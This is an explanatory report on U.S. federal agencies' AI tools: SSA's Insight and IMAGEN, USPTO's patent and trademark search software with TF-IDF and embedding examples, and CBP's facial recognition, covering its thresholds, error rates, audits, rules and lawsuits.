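Even when Insight works perfectly, its flags depend on old job data. The Department of Labor stopped updating the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* in 1991, according to the Social Security Administration's *Occupational Information System (OIS) Project*. Insight can therefore correctly find that a claimant meets the listed requirements of a job that has changed completely or hardly exists anymore. SSA has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on newer data. But Government Executive's *Social Security occupational data update appears stalled after agency drops regulatory overhaul* (2025) reports that the update was part of a regulatory overhaul the Trump administration abandoned in November 2025, and that it now appears to have no timeline.

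### Social Security's newer tools

In its January 2024 list of AI uses, the Social Security Administration (SSA, 2024) described Insight as software for both hearing and appeals staff. *INSIGHT*, a federal data catalog record updated in March 2025, gives a similar description. SSA reported 33 AI uses for 2025 and classed nine as high-impact, according to a tally in AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*.

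A newer tool, Intelligent Medical-Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN), analyzes the claimant's medical records instead of the decision. In 2020 SSA still had most of these records as page images, which software could not easily search. IMAGEN turns clinical text into data and helps staff find relevant visits, reports and lab results, according to ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)*. The federal Technology Modernization Fund is paying to improve the tool, as described in the fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*.

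A search tool for medical records has to miss very little. Engstrom and colleagues warned in 2020 that one overlooked doctor's note could be grounds for reversing a decision. Tests of IMAGEN therefore need to measure how much relevant evidence it misses, as well as how much time it saves.

According to the law firm Woods & Woods, SSA has also introduced software that records hearings and produces transcripts. Errors in a transcript could affect an appeal, because the reviewers were not at the hearing.

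SSA's average processing time for a hearing was 532 days in January 2019. It has since fallen to 265 days, the lowest in two decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. SSA's commissioner credited better technology, cooperation with the states and a focus on efficiency, so the figures do not show how much any AI tool contributed. In a review of SSA's technology spending, GAO warned that the agency might not know whether its existing systems still met its needs unless it had a process for reviewing them. The inspector general had found the same weakness in SSA's tracking of Insight.

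### Classifying patent applications

Insight checks one document against known rules, but text tools at USPTO had to help patent examiners find the few relevant documents among millions. USPTO received 643,349 patent filings in 2018, and applicants waited an average of 15.8 months for a first response.

Where an examiner looks for earlier patents and publications depends partly on the codes USPTO uses to classify the application. The codes also determine which examining unit receives it. They form a hierarchy, so an invention might be classified under physics, then measuring instruments, then the measurement of length.

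A contractor assigned the codes, apparently with a supervised model and human experts. The model used the application's description, drawings and claims (the sentences that define what the patent would cover). The experts supplied the correct codes for training, and had to relabel old applications when the coding scheme changed. Engstrom and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the model, but they cite a 2016 GAO survey in which 75% of examiners said they had encountered misclassified applications. That figure doesn't measure how many applications had the wrong code.

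### From keywords to Sigma and embeddings

In 2020 examiners mainly used Boolean search, which matches exact words and lets users combine them with terms such as AND and OR. A search for "bicycle AND ratchet" returns only documents that contain both words, and it returns all of them. Examiners can see why a document appeared, but the search misses inventions described in different words.

USPTO developed an alternative called Sigma, which ranked documents by TF-IDF, or "term frequency–inverse document frequency". This method gives a document more points when it uses a search word often, and gives rare words more weight than common ones. A standard version of the formula is:

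score(word, document) = tf × ln(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word appears in the document, N is the total number of documents, df is the number of documents that contain the word, and ln is the natural logarithm. A document's total score is the sum of its scores for each search word.

Suppose an examiner searches three patents for "bicycle ratchet device". All three contain "device", so its weight is ln(3/3) = 0. Two contain "bicycle", so its weight is ln(3/2), or about 0.41. Only one contains "ratchet", so its weight is ln(3/1), or about 1.10.

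| Patent | "device" | "bicycle" | "ratchet" | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 times | 4 times | 0 times | 1.62 |
| B | 2 times | 1 time | 3 times | 3.70 |
| C | 9 times | 0 times | 0 times | 0 |

Patent B ranks first even though patent A uses the search words more often in total, because "ratchet" is rare in this collection.

USPTO piloted Sigma but never deployed it, because it made only examiners with a computer science background more efficient. Engstrom and colleagues also say that only these examiners reported positive experiences, so the evidence for this may be mainly user opinion. They contrast Sigma with Insight, whose developer had done the users' job himself. The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that Insight was the better tool. USPTO at least used its pilot to reject a tool that most examiners could not use well, while SSA expanded Insight without measuring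 its effect on hearing decisions.

TF-IDF also fails to match related words, and no change to the interface would fix that. A patent for a "velocipede with a pawl mechanism" would score zero in the example, even though a velocipede can be a bicycle and a pawl is the catch in a ratchet. USPTO planned to address this with embeddings, which give similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, so the software could add "velocipede" to a search for "bicycle". But opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" also appear in similar contexts, and confusing them could matter a great deal in a patent.

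Embeddings could also let examiners use a whole claim as a search query, which examiners had said they wanted. Engstrom and colleagues thought deep learning could also help with scientific papers and foreign-language documents. They expected it to work less well in new fields, where the technology and its vocabulary change quickly.

### Search notes, unions and gaming

USPTO requires examiners to record how they searched. Supervisors use these notes to judge junior examiners' work, and examiners of related applications can reuse the searches. In patent lawsuits, the notes help in assessing how thoroughly the examiner looked for earlier inventions. A Boolean query is a useful record because it shows exactly which words the examiner tried. If the examiner pastes a claim into a neural search engine, the notes may reveal little about the examiner's skill or why the engine missed a document. USPTO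 could save the query, results and model version so that someone could repeat the search, but this would not explain the ranking.

The law does not clearly require the USPTO to explain its classifications or search results. Leaving them unexplained is mainly a problem of quality control, because a human examiner still writes the reasons for refusing a patent.

Engstrom and colleagues also expected examiners' unions to object if USPTO used AI to justify giving examiners less time per application, if AI threatened jobs, or if the software was hard to use. Faster searching does not necessarily justify a shorter examination, because the examiner still has to read the results and decide whether they make the invention obvious.

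Applicants might also try to exploit the software. They could describe a familiar part in unusual language so that the search misses earlier patents, or word a claim so that the classifier sends it to an examining unit that grants more applications. "Government by Algorithm" presents these as possibilities and gives no examples of either. Unusual wording can already defeat an exact keyword search. Embeddings should make the simplest version of this trick harder, but more sophisticated applicants could test different wordings on a similar model before they file.

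Patent applicants have a duty of candor, which requires them to disclose information they know is important to whether USPTO should grant the patent. A serious violation can invalidate the whole patent. But an applicant who knows of no particular earlier patent can still word an application in a way that makes earlier patents hard to find. Engstrom and colleagues suggested that USPTO clarify whether the duty covers such conduct. They also suggested using section 112 of the patent law, which requires a clear description of the invention, to reject applications worded to mislead the search software.

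## Facial recognition at the border and image search for trademarks

CBP uses software to check that travelers are who they say they are, and USPTO tried similar software to find existing logos that resemble a new one. Both use a neural network to turn a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the software compares with the embeddings of stored pictures. Engineers train a face network by adjusting its weights until two photos of the same person produce similar embeddings and photos of different people do not.

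A common way to compare embeddings is to multiply their corresponding numbers and add the products. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose a traveler's new photo gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), her passport photo gives (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a stranger's photo gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). Her two photos score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. Her new photo and the stranger's score 0.48.

A face matcher has to give a yes or no while the traveler waits, so its operators set a threshold for the score. At 0.9, the software would accept the passport photo and reject the stranger's. Trademark search does not need a threshold, because the software lists stored logos from most to least similar and an examiner decides whether any of them is similar enough to confuse buyers.

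### A passenger at the departure gate

CBP launched its facial recognition program in 2017. The program matches faces using a system called the Traveler Verification Service. CBP's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), a Homeland Security rule on photographing noncitizens, describes how that system works today.

Before an international flight, the airline sends CBP the passenger list. CBP builds a gallery of those passengers' photos from passports, visas, immigration applications and earlier border inspections, and the service converts the photos into embeddings. At the gate, a camera that usually belongs to the airline or airport photographs each passenger and sends the picture to the service, which compares it with the whole gallery. The service then sends the airline "match" or "no match" and a code that identifies the booking. Some airlines accept a match instead of a boarding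 pass.

If there is no match, the gate agent checks the passport by hand. CBP officers are not usually at the gate, but they get an alert on their phones and may come to question the passenger.

When travelers arrive, CBP photographs them with its own cameras, and the face match brings up their records without a passport scan. An officer still decides whether to admit each person and can take fingerprints if the match fails. CBP has no passenger list for people who walk across a land border, so the software compares the new photo only with the one in the traveler's document.

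A match can fail for reasons other than a difference between two photos. CBP may have no photo of a first-time visitor who didn't need a visa, or may have looked for the wrong person because of an error in the passenger list. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-matching software for the government, found that every algorithm did much better when the gallery held several photos of each traveler.

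### Setting the threshold

CBP requires the system to match at least 97% of the travelers it covers and to keep false acceptances to 0.1% or less. According to CBP's internal analysis, the actual match rate is at least 98% and the false acceptance rate is 0.02%. The rule does not include the rates at any other threshold.

Homeland Security's figures on visa overstays imply that about 39 million noncitizens who had come by air or sea were due to leave in fiscal year 2023. Suppose all of them had gone through face matching on departure, along with 10,000 impostors using other people's passports. The middle row of this table uses CBP's estimated rates. The rates in the other rows and the number of impostors are invented.

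| Threshold | Genuine travelers not matched | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1%, or 390,000 | 0.1%, or 10 |
| CBP's estimated rates | 2%, or 780,000 | 0.02%, or 2 |
| Higher | 4%, or 1,560,000 | 0.01%, or 1 |

Raising the threshold from CBP's level would stop one more impostor and send another 780,000 honest people to a manual passport check. That check is usually a small inconvenience, which may be why CBP's targets allow far more missed matches than false matches. Some of the 780,000 would match on a second photo. Others have no photo in the gallery, so a lower threshold would not help them.

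The figures in the impostor column are less certain. Impostors can choose passports of people they resemble, so they may fool the system more often than random strangers. CBP also describes the 0.1% limit as a share of all travelers covered, rather than of impostors. Taken literally, its 0.02% estimate would mean 7,800 false acceptances among 39 million travelers, and CBP doesn't explain in the rule how it measured this rate.

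False matches also become more likely as the gallery grows. If a stranger has a probability p of matching any one photo, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N photos is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 0.03% when searching a flight of 300 people and 63% when searching a database of a million. An agency that searches a large database therefore has to set a stricter threshold than one that searches a single flight, and will miss more true matches as a result.

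### The iris scanner and dependence on contractors

CBP also tested iris scanners but chose facial recognition, partly because the government already had huge numbers of passport and visa photos, whereas CBP would have had to collect iris scans itself. The iris scanners often failed to capture a usable image, while travelers already knew how to stand for a photo.

In an internal report on an iris scanner, not the face system, CBP said it could not determine the cause of the failures because the contractor's technology was proprietary. Bloomberg Law reported that CBP dropped its iris plan after the contractor could not explain the flaws, but Engstrom and colleagues do not say that secrecy caused CBP to drop it. In the 2025 rule, CBP says that iris scans worked very well when it had something to compare them with, but that it usually didn't, and that the equipment was slower and more expensive.

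The episode is still relevant to the face system because CBP bought that from contractors too. Unisys was the main contractor in 2020, and the system appeared to combine products from NEC and Cognitec. Engstrom and colleagues warned that an agency without access to a contractor's technology may be unable to repair it or notice an attack on it. Engstrom told Bloomberg Law that companies might also use trade secret law to keep technical details out of court.

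When members of the public asked what data and models CBP used for face matching, CBP replied in the 2025 rule that the information was proprietary. CBP can measure error rates without this information, since it needs only photos and results, but finding out why the software fails for a particular group or camera is much harder without it.

### Error rates for different groups

Many early face-matching systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned people. Vendors had greatly reduced the gap by 2020, though "Government by Algorithm" still describes the systems as far from perfect. Accuracy varies so much between products that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. In the NIST results that CBP cites, the share of missed matches ranged from below 0.5% for some algorithms to above 10% for others, and some algorithms had no detectable difference in false matches between demographic groups.

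CBP says that its supplier ranks in the top five in most categories of a recent NIST test, and that its own data show no measurable difference in match rates by age, sex or nationality. CBP does not record race, so it uses citizenship as a stand-in, which works poorly for countries with racially mixed populations, including the United States. For example, if the system failed to match 5% of a group that made up a tenth of US travelers, and 1.7% of everyone else, the failure rate for US citizens as a whole would still be about 2%.

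### Opting out, keeping photos and auditing airlines

US citizens can decline the photo and ask for a manual check. CBP was slow to make this clear, and few people opt out. In one audit before the 2020 report, 16 passengers on 12 flights did. CBP now estimates that 0.28% of travelers leaving by air and 0.13% of citizens arriving by air opt out.

These rates could mean that most people don't mind or that many don't know they have a choice. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2020) found that CBP's privacy notices were inconsistent, and GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) found that signs were still not always current or available. CBP also acknowledges complaints from citizens who say they were sent for extra inspection or told they could not board after opting out. CBP had already obtained decades of passport photos from the State Department without asking the people in them,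 and opting out does not undo that.

Noncitizens have no such choice under the rule that took effect on December 26, 2025. It also ended the photograph exemption for those under 14 or over 79. CBP argues that photographing children will help it combat trafficking and link their childhood records to their adult ones.

In 2020, CBP could keep noncitizens' photos for up to 15 years. It now keeps them in the matching service for at most 14 days. But it also sends photos of noncitizens who must provide biometrics to a central Homeland Security database, which holds some records for up to 75 years. CBP says it deletes citizens' photos within 12 hours of confirming their citizenship, except for members of Global Entry, its program for preapproved travelers.

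An early agreement between CBP and its partners did not rule out "commercial opportunities", so an airline might have been free to sell the photos it took. CBP's current terms require partners to delete photos as soon as they send them to CBP. CBP relies on audits to enforce this, but by May 2020 it had audited only one of its 27 airline partners, according to MeriTalk. It had completed five audits by July 2022, as HSToday's *GAO Says CBP Needs to Expand Facial Recognition Program Awareness* reports, and 14 by the time of the 2025 rule. CBP says none of the audits found a partner keeping photos in violation of the terms.

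GAO's 2020 review also found that face matching at departure met CBP's accuracy requirements, but CBP was not fully monitoring the system's performance. The system had missed a separate goal of photographing 97% of travelers. MeriTalk attributes the shortfall to inconsistent practice by airlines. A match rate based only on the photos taken would leave out travelers whom airlines did not photograph. By July 2022, CBP had carried out two of the review's five recommendations, according to GAO. CBP now says it has addressed all five.

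### Searches and rulemaking

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, but courts give the government wide latitude at the border. As of 2020, no court had ruled on whether facial recognition counts as a search. In its 2025 rule, CBP argues that it has a legitimate interest in confirming travelers' identities, that taking a photo is not invasive, and that Congress ordered it to build an entry and exit system. These are good arguments that the practice is reasonable at a border, but they would carry less weight elsewhere.

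In 2011, a federal appeals court in Washington held that the Transportation Security Administration needed to go through notice and comment before using body scanners at airports. Engstrom and colleagues thought the same reasoning might apply to CBP's face matching, though CBP could have claimed an exemption for foreign affairs or where the procedure is impractical. They also noted that Congress had repeatedly ordered the collection of biometrics from foreigners but had never clearly authorized facial recognition for citizens. CBP relies on a statute that lets officers consider evidence about any person's right to enter, and points out that citizens take part voluntarily.

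Homeland Security did propose a rule in November 2020. It received 320 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule in October 2025 without substantive changes. The rule largely answers the procedural objection for noncitizens from now on, but CBP had already put face matching in every airport that receives international travelers before the rule was adopted. The earlier regulations had limited biometric exit tests to 15 air and sea ports, yet GAO counted 32 airports using facial recognition for departures in July 2022. CBP describes the additional sites as voluntary partnerships, and the airlines and airports did choose to take part.

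### Wider use since 2020

CBP has verified more than a billion travelers by face and detected 600,000 who had overstayed, according to El Imparcial's *CBP verifica la identidad de más de mil millones de viajeros* (2026). In the 2025 rule, CBP credits the technology with catching more than 2,000 impostors at entry since 2018. The impostor figure is better evidence of what face matching adds, because passenger lists alone can reveal many overstays. Travelers whom CBP identifies as overstays at the departure gate are already leaving, but the record can bar them from returning for years.

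The main gap is at the land border, where screening of people in vehicles and checks on departing travelers remained incomplete in October 2026 (McConvey, 2026, *Land crossings remain the missing link in US biometric border system*). CBP has started testing cameras that recognize people leaving on foot without making them stop (Kimery, 2026, *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit*). It also wants similar cameras for Global Entry at 38 airport terminals (Kimery, 2026, *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals*). Engstrom and colleagues explained in 2020 that recognizing people as they walk is harder than using a kiosk because the software has to find faces in video, cope with blur and avoid counting the same person twice.

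CBP says in the 2025 rule that its entry and exit program is "not a surveillance program" and operates only where people already have to show identification. A lawsuit in Illinois challenges a different use. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*, the suit alleges that Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets Homeland Security agents scan faces in the field, checks those faces against the Traveler Verification Service and other databases. If that is correct, agents are using a system that CBP built for border identity checks to identify people who have not presented themselves for one. They may also be searching far more photos than a flight's gallery contains, which would increase the risk of false matches.

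Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS' use of facial recognition against protesters* describes a suit by residents of Portland, Maine, whom agents scanned while they observed immigration arrests. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued in California in July 2026. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government rescinded a 2023 Homeland Security directive on facial recognition, which EPIC lists among the policies that had constrained surveillance of protesters. All three cases concern scanning in the field rather than the 2025 rule on entry and exit.

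### Design codes and image search for trademarks

USPTO received 638,847 trademark filings in 2018 and had 579 attorneys to examine them. Other staff first assigned design codes to each logo by hand. The puma in Puma's logo, for example, gets the code for tigers and other large cats. The attorney then reviewed the codes, looked up other logos that shared them, and searched separately for any words in the logo. The code search could miss an earlier logo that had been given the wrong code.

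One USPTO prototype was a convolutional neural network, which detects small patterns such as edges and combines them into larger shapes. It turned each logo into an embedding and suggested which codes applied. USPTO also tried to improve the results with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images.

A second prototype took a logo and returned a ranked list of the stored images that looked most like it. It apparently was not trained on logos that examiners had found to conflict, so it measured visual similarity rather than the likelihood that buyers would be confused. Two nearly identical stars may not confuse buyers if one is on tires and the other on cakes. Engstrom and colleagues suggested that the software should also compare the goods and services that each trademark covers.

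They described the performance of the prototypes as "suboptimal" and gave no figures. One cause was that some codes had fewer examples than others. A model has few examples of a rare code to learn from, and it could look accurate without ever suggesting that code, as with rare errors in Insight.

Duplicate images were another problem. If a company has registered the same logo several times for different products, the copies can fill the top of the search results and push down a similar logo from another company. Copies can also make a model seem better than it is if some are in the training data and others are in the test data.

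The prototypes also had trouble with text. An image network may treat letters as shapes, so it can fail to match two logos that use the same word in different typefaces. Engstrom and colleagues proposed that the software first separate a logo into its elements, then read the words as text and assign a code to each picture.

USPTO has better data for testing such a tool than the SEC has for insider trading. It could run previously refused logos through the search and count how often the earlier trademark that led to the refusal appears in the first 50 results. This would show whether the software can find the conflicts that attorneys caught, but it would not reveal the ones they missed. The ranking matters because an attorney can dismiss an irrelevant logo in a few seconds but would probably never reach a conflicting one in 5,000th place.

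As with patents, applicants might try to fool the search, here by altering their logo so that a conflicting one ranks lower in the results. They must swear that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody else has the right to use a confusingly similar trademark, but Engstrom and colleagues thought this requirement might not cover such tricks. A large change to the logo might also make it no longer confusingly similar. A change that buyers would hardly notice is a harder problem if it gives the image a very different embedding.
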